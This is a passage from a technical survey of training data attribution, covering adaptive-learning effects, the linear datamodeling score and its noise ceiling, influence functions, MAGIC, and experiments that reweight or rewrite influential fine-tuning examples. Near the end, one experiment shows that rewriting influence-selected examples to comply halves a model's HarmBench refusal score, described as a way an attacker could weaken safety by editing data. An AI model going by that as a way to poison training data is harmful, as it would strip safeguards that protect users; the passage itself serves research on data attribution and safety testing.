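All these designs treat the training data as fixed, so they don't cover learners whose actions affect the data they receive later, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* defines the effect of a chosen interaction for this case. The history through that interaction stays the same, but the learner skips the update from it and then collects new data. The effect is a comparison of this learner's average final output with that of the original learner from the same point.

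Attribution methods for ordinary training hold the later data fixed, which the paper calls replay. The paper proves that, for a small change in an interaction's weight, the full effect is the average replay effect plus a correction for the resulting change in the probabilities of later data. The correction is zero when the learner can't affect those data.

Records of past training aren't always enough to recover the correction. In one example from the paper, the learner's state is 0 after a normal first update and −1 if the learner skips that update. The environment then sends the final output, which is 1 with probability σ(γ × state) and 0 otherwise. Here σ is the logistic function, so σ(0) = 0.5. The next table compares three environments that differ only in γ.

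| γ | Chance of a 1 in the records | Chance of a 1 without the update | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The records look the same in all three environments, because the state was always 0 when the environment sent the number. Replay reuses the recorded number, so it gives an effect of zero in each. Even with unlimited records and every possible replay, we couldn't determine the sign of the effect.

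The paper proves that the effect is identifiable under these conditions:

- The learner affects later data only through its choice of actions. Given the past and the action, the situations it faces and the rewards it receives don't depend on its internal state.
- The analyst knows the rule for updating the learner and the probabilities with which it chooses actions.
- The original learner could have produced any sequence of data that the altered learner might produce.
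- The records determine the value of the final output for each learner the change could lead to.

The analyst can then weight each recorded future by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to choose its actions. If the altered learner chooses an action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the weight is 1.2. Over 20 such choices, the weights multiply to 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so estimates from long records can be very noisy. Each training run also has only one recorded future, so a single run gives a poor estimate even when the effect is identifiable.

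A language model trained on a fixed list of problems with an automatic grader could meet the first condition. A chatbot that learns from its users probably wouldn't, because they may change their questions as its behaviour changes. If we don't know how their questions change, we can't determine the effect from the records alone.

Replay can even give the wrong sign. In another example from the paper, a learner chooses between two arms that pay a reward of 0 or 1. Arm 1 always pays 1. Suppose arm 0 does so 99% of the time. The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing arm 1, chooses it, receives a reward and raises the chance to 50%. It then makes a second choice, followed by a large update. With a step size of 2 for that update, the learner ends with a 98% chance of choosing arm 1 if its second choice was arm 1, and a 2% chance if it chose arm 0 and got a reward.

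Giving more weight to the first reward makes arm 1 more likely at the second choice and therefore more likely to dominate at the end. This effect is about +0.25 per unit of weight under the paper's formulas. Replay keeps the second choice fixed and gives an estimate of about −0.02. The estimate is negative because the update rule divides each reward by the probability of the chosen action. When arm 1 is already more likely, a second reward for it raises its probability less, and a reward for arm 0 lowers arm 1's probability more.

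If no action's probability gets close to 0 or 1, the difference between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so replay is a good approximation for small updates. For larger updates, the analyst can let the data respond to the change for a limited number of rounds before fixing the probabilities of later data. The paper gives a bound on the error from ignoring later responses.

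## Checking an attribution against new interventions

Many attribution methods rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data used to compute the scores. Anyone who can retrain the model can still check the scores from any method. The analyst chooses training sets that weren't used to compute the scores, predicts from the scores what the model will output after training on each set, then trains on each one and compares the actual output with the prediction. The claims this check can support depend on which training sets the analyst chooses.

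### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard version of this check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researchers saw problems with the alternatives: looking through the top-ranked examples is subjective, calculating true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values for comparison often takes too much computation, and success at a related task, such as finding wrong labels, may depend on details of that task.

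For one test input, the analyst computes the LDS as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the target output.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the m predictions and the m outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

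The method's overall LDS is the average over test inputs. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 models are enough in practice. The check needs far fewer models than estimating each example's effect does, because it only concerns the sums.

In regression on random subsets, as in *Datamodels*, the scores are fitted to make this kind of prediction, so Park and colleagues treat the method as an "oracle" that needs a lot of computation. Their own method, TRAK, approximates the network by a logistic regression on the network's gradients, for which an accurate leave-one-out formula exists. On CIFAR-10 and on QNLI, a language task, TRAK could match the LDS of *Datamodels* with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

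A rank correlation ignores the size of the predictions. Multiplying every predicted change by 50 would leave a method's LDS the same. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true losses. A developer who needs to know how much the loss will change should also look at the prediction errors.

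### The ceiling set by seed noise

Even perfect knowledge of the average output for every subset would not give an LDS of 1, because the retrained models also differ by seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much this lowers the score. Let σ_F² be the variance of the average output across subsets, σ_ε² the variance between seeds on the same subset, and λ = σ_ε²/σ_F². The analyst trains R models per subset and averages their outputs.

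1. The seed noise has mean zero and is independent of the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs.
2. It raises the variance of the averaged outputs from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the measured correlation is the noise-free one divided by √(1 + λ/R).

The highest possible correlation is therefore 1/√(1 + λ/R). The formula is exact for ordinary correlations, and Vary and colleagues found that rank correlations differed from these by at most about 0.02. The table gives this maximum for the median λ they measured in three settings, where each subset contained half the data.

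| Model and data | λ | Ceiling with 1 seed | Ceiling with 5 seeds | Ceiling with 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With one seed per subset, a score of 0.45 would be close to perfect on CIFAR-10 but mediocre on QNLI. Scores from papers that used different numbers of seeds aren't comparable either. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the LDS of several methods improved with more seeds per subset. The formula predicts this improvement even if the attributions stay the same.

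The analyst can correct the correlation for seed noise instead of training more seeds to average the noise away. Suppose each subset is trained with two seeds. The two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and outputs from different seeds on the same subset have a variance of 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the remaining 1.0 of the 2.7 is signal. Dividing a measured correlation of 0.30 by √(1.0/2.7) gives a corrected correlation of 0.49. In the three settings of Vary and colleagues, a correction of this kind reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

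Using few subsets also biases the score downwards. If the true rank correlation is 0.5, ten subsets give about 0.46 on average (for normally distributed data). Averaging over thousands of test inputs doesn't remove the bias, because every input's score has the same bias. Vary and colleagues remove it with a classical formula. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96.

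Error bars don't reveal either bias. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, reports that the LDS changed little with new seeds for the attributed models or new sets of subsets, except for methods that scored near zero. But seed noise in the retrained models lowers the score by about the same amount in each repetition. Error bars should be computed by resampling the subsets rather than the test inputs, because the test inputs all share the same retrained models.

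The ceiling is much lower when each subset leaves out only a little data. If effects are additive, removing a random 1% of the data instead of half reduces σ_F² by a factor of about 25. With the same seed noise, λ on CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and the ceiling with one seed would be 0.11. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take about 370 seeds per subset. Checking predictions about small removals is therefore practical only if the seed is fixed or training is much less noisy.

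### What a high score shows

A high LDS shows that the scores predict how the output varies across random subsets of the chosen size. The additive scores that predict this variation best are the average effects under the same sampling rule, so a high LDS is good evidence that the scores as a whole approximate those effects. Using the scores to predict what happens when one example or a selected group is removed means extrapolating beyond the subsets tested.

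The three-example set from earlier (a, its duplicate a′, and b) shows how wrong this can be. Each copy's fitted score is its average effect, 1 − p, and b's score is 0.5. The last row gives the ordinary correlation between predictions and outputs on new random subsets drawn with the same p.

| Removed from the full set | True loss | Predicted, fit at p = 0.5 | Predicted, fit at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
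| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| a and a′ | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Correlation on new subsets | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Both fits do equally well on new random subsets, because the additive part accounts for three-quarters of the variance at either p. But the fit at p = 0.5 mispredicts the loss from removing one copy, and the fit at p = 0.9 mispredicts the loss from removing both. Only 1% of random subsets at p = 0.9 lack both copies, so these subsets provide little evidence about the loss from removing both. Using p = 0.5 isn't safe in general either. With ten copies, the scores would add up to only 0.02, while the true loss from removing all ten would be 1.

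In a large dataset, the LDS is even less informative about single examples. If 50,000 photographs have additive effects of equal size, each accounts for 1/50,000 of the variance across subsets. A method could be completely wrong about one photograph without visibly changing its LDS.

Large targeted removals are also a problem, because a random half of the data rarely leaves out an entire large group. It usually contains about half of the group, and the chance that it omits all of 20 chosen photographs is about one in a million. Such a group therefore needs its own retraining test, like those in *Datamodels*. Comparing the result with a separate run that removes 20 random photographs shows how much of the change depends on which photographs were removed.

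### Influence functions as estimators

Influence functions avoid retraining, so the LDS is a natural test of how well they predict the results of retraining. Park and colleagues found that influence functions did much worse than TRAK on neural networks for standard image and language tasks.

Neural networks rarely train to the single minimum that the classical derivation assumes, so the Hessian may not have an inverse. To get an invertible matrix, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative in any direction, and add a small positive constant to its diagonal.

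*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the modified formula approximates a quantity it named the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this function describes adjusting the finished model to raise or lower the loss on one example, with penalties for moving the parameters or the outputs far from where training left them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as the exact influence for this adjusted model. An influence function can therefore accurately predict the effect of a small adjustment and still wrongly predict the effect of training from scratch without the example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, attribute the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining to the shape of the loss, differences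 in initialization and the dynamics of optimization.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, instead computes the exact influence of each example's weight on one particular training run:

1. Train the model once, saving enough information to recover its state at every step.
2. Compute how the target output depends on the final parameters.
3. Work backwards through the run. At each step, compute how the weights of the examples in the batch affected the output through that update, and how the output depends on the model's state before the update.
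4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

The result is the rate at which the output changes when the example's weight changes. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing the example by treating this rate as constant until the weight reaches zero. This approximation fails for training procedures that respond erratically to small changes in weight.

Because the retrained models use the same seed as the original, seed noise doesn't keep the LDS below 1. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B fine-tuned to follow instructions. With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS on Gemma-2B was 0.97, about the same as on CIFAR-10, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, so they needed no rescaling. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics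 processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC's computing time grows in proportion to the number of test images, while theirs hardly grows.

The LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. They attribute this to curvature, since the rate at full weight becomes a poorer guide as more weights go to zero. Duplicates can make the rate a poor guide even in a small removal. Suppose the output in the three-example set stays at 1.5 until both copies have almost no weight. The rate for each copy is then zero, so MAGIC would predict no change from removing both, when the output would actually fall by 1. Random 1% removals would omit both copies only about once in 10,000 subsets. The high scores are therefore strong evidence about small random removals from a known run, but a developer who wants to remove a group of near-duplicates would need a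 separate test.

### Reweighting and rewriting selected examples

Developers often use influence scores to choose examples to remove or emphasize. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether choosing examples this way changes a model's behaviour more than choosing them at random. The behaviour was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no known answer or has a false premise.

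In one study, researchers fine-tuned four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instructions and responses. For each one, they used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example influenced the model's likelihood of abstaining on 300 separate questions. They then selected the 1,600 most "helpful" examples, which should make abstention more likely, and the 1,600 most "harmful" ones. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and replaced the responses. They retrained every version from the same base model with the same data order, and applied the same changes to matched random groups.

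Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than those of randomly selected examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples, also gave no consistent pattern. Replacing the responses worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues replaced the selected responses with statements that the model could not answer the question.

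| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Some of the increase came from the model declining too often. For Qwen3.5-2B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 75% to 64% after the "harmful" examples were rewritten. The increase was still fairly specific, since it was largest for the kinds of questions used to compute the influence scores.

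There are several reasons why the selected examples might barely beat random ones when only their weights change. Influence estimates the effect of a very small change in one example's weight, but the experiment removed 1,600 examples at once. Other examples may teach the same behaviour, so deleting the selected ones makes little difference. The effect may be too small to distinguish from noise between checkpoints. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

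Rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it. Many of the selected instructions concerned unanswerable questions, and some of the original responses contained made-up answers. One example classed as harmful asked whether two obscure pieces of music were similar, and the response described what they had in common. Rewriting it removes the bad answer, as deletion would, and also adds a demonstration of abstaining on a relevant question. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new responses, the examples they had classed as harmful now had a positive influence.

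The two experiments have different alternatives in Holland's terms, because deletion compares the old response with no example, while rewriting compares it with a new response. The success of rewriting shows that influence scores can be used to find good places to edit the data. It doesn't show that the original examples caused the model's existing behaviour, and the weak effects of deletion are evidence that the model didn't depend much on them as a group.

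A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar result. OLMo2-7B scored 0.84 on HarmBench, where a higher score means safer responses. Deleting the most "helpful" examples lowered the score to 0.83, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.81. Rewriting the "helpful" examples to comply lowered it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random ones. A developer who tested only deletion would have missed how far an attacker could lower the score by editing the same examples.

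### Four kinds of validity

An accurate estimate can mislead as much as a noisy one if it measures the wrong effect. König and colleagues sort such problems into four types of validity adapted from the social sciences. The table applies them to a claim that a set of documents caused a language model to give harmful answers.

| Type | Question | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable despite limited, noisy data? | The documents had the largest effects in a few runs, but fresh runs give much smaller ones |
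| Internal | Does the estimate reflect a causal effect? | The documents always entered training with others from the same website |
| External | Does the effect apply to the training procedure in question? | The experiment used a small model, but the claim is about a large one |
| Construct | Do the treatment and outcome match the question? | The experiment measured the loss on a few sentences, but the concern is harmful answers in conversation |

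Methods that save computation tend to weaken at least one type of validity. Experiments with small models can have strong statistical and internal validity, but their external validity is uncertain. Comparisons within a single run are open to interference, which threatens internal validity, and they give averages that may not apply to a particular document. Influence functions replace removal with a small reduction in weight, which weakens construct validity, and they only approximate the effect of that reduction. A study that combines several of these methods has the problems of each.

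Using fine-tuning to estimate the effects of pretraining is an example of weak construct validity, and it tends to overestimate leakage. Suppose a company wants to know whether pretraining on private documents would let users extract them. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of the right model for five passes, flipping a coin in each run to decide whether to include each document, and achieve excellent statistical and internal validity. But if the company would use each document only once in pretraining, the experiment measures a different effect, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this. The company might then give up performance for protection it doesn't need.

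A high LDS from fresh retraining mainly supports the statistical and internal validity of predictions about random subsets. Applying the scores to a larger model, or to the deletion of a whole source, requires further evidence for the other two types of validity.

### A checklist for readers

1. What is the estimand? Look for the target output, the exact change to the data, the baseline training set, and whether the effect is for one seed or an average.
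2. What made inclusion vary? Coin flips give the strongest evidence. If a crawler, a filter or a publication date decided, look for the assumption that replaces randomization.
3. Did the selected examples have a larger effect than random ones? The comparison should apply the same change to the same number of examples, with similar lengths and sources.
4. How uncertain is the result? Look for the number of runs and seeds, the noise ceiling for any LDS, and whether fresh runs confirmed the largest effects.
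5. How close was the test to the intervention that someone will carry out? If a company plans to delete a website from the pretraining data of a large model, an LDS from random halves of a small dataset is weak evidence, and a smaller pretraining run without that website is much better.
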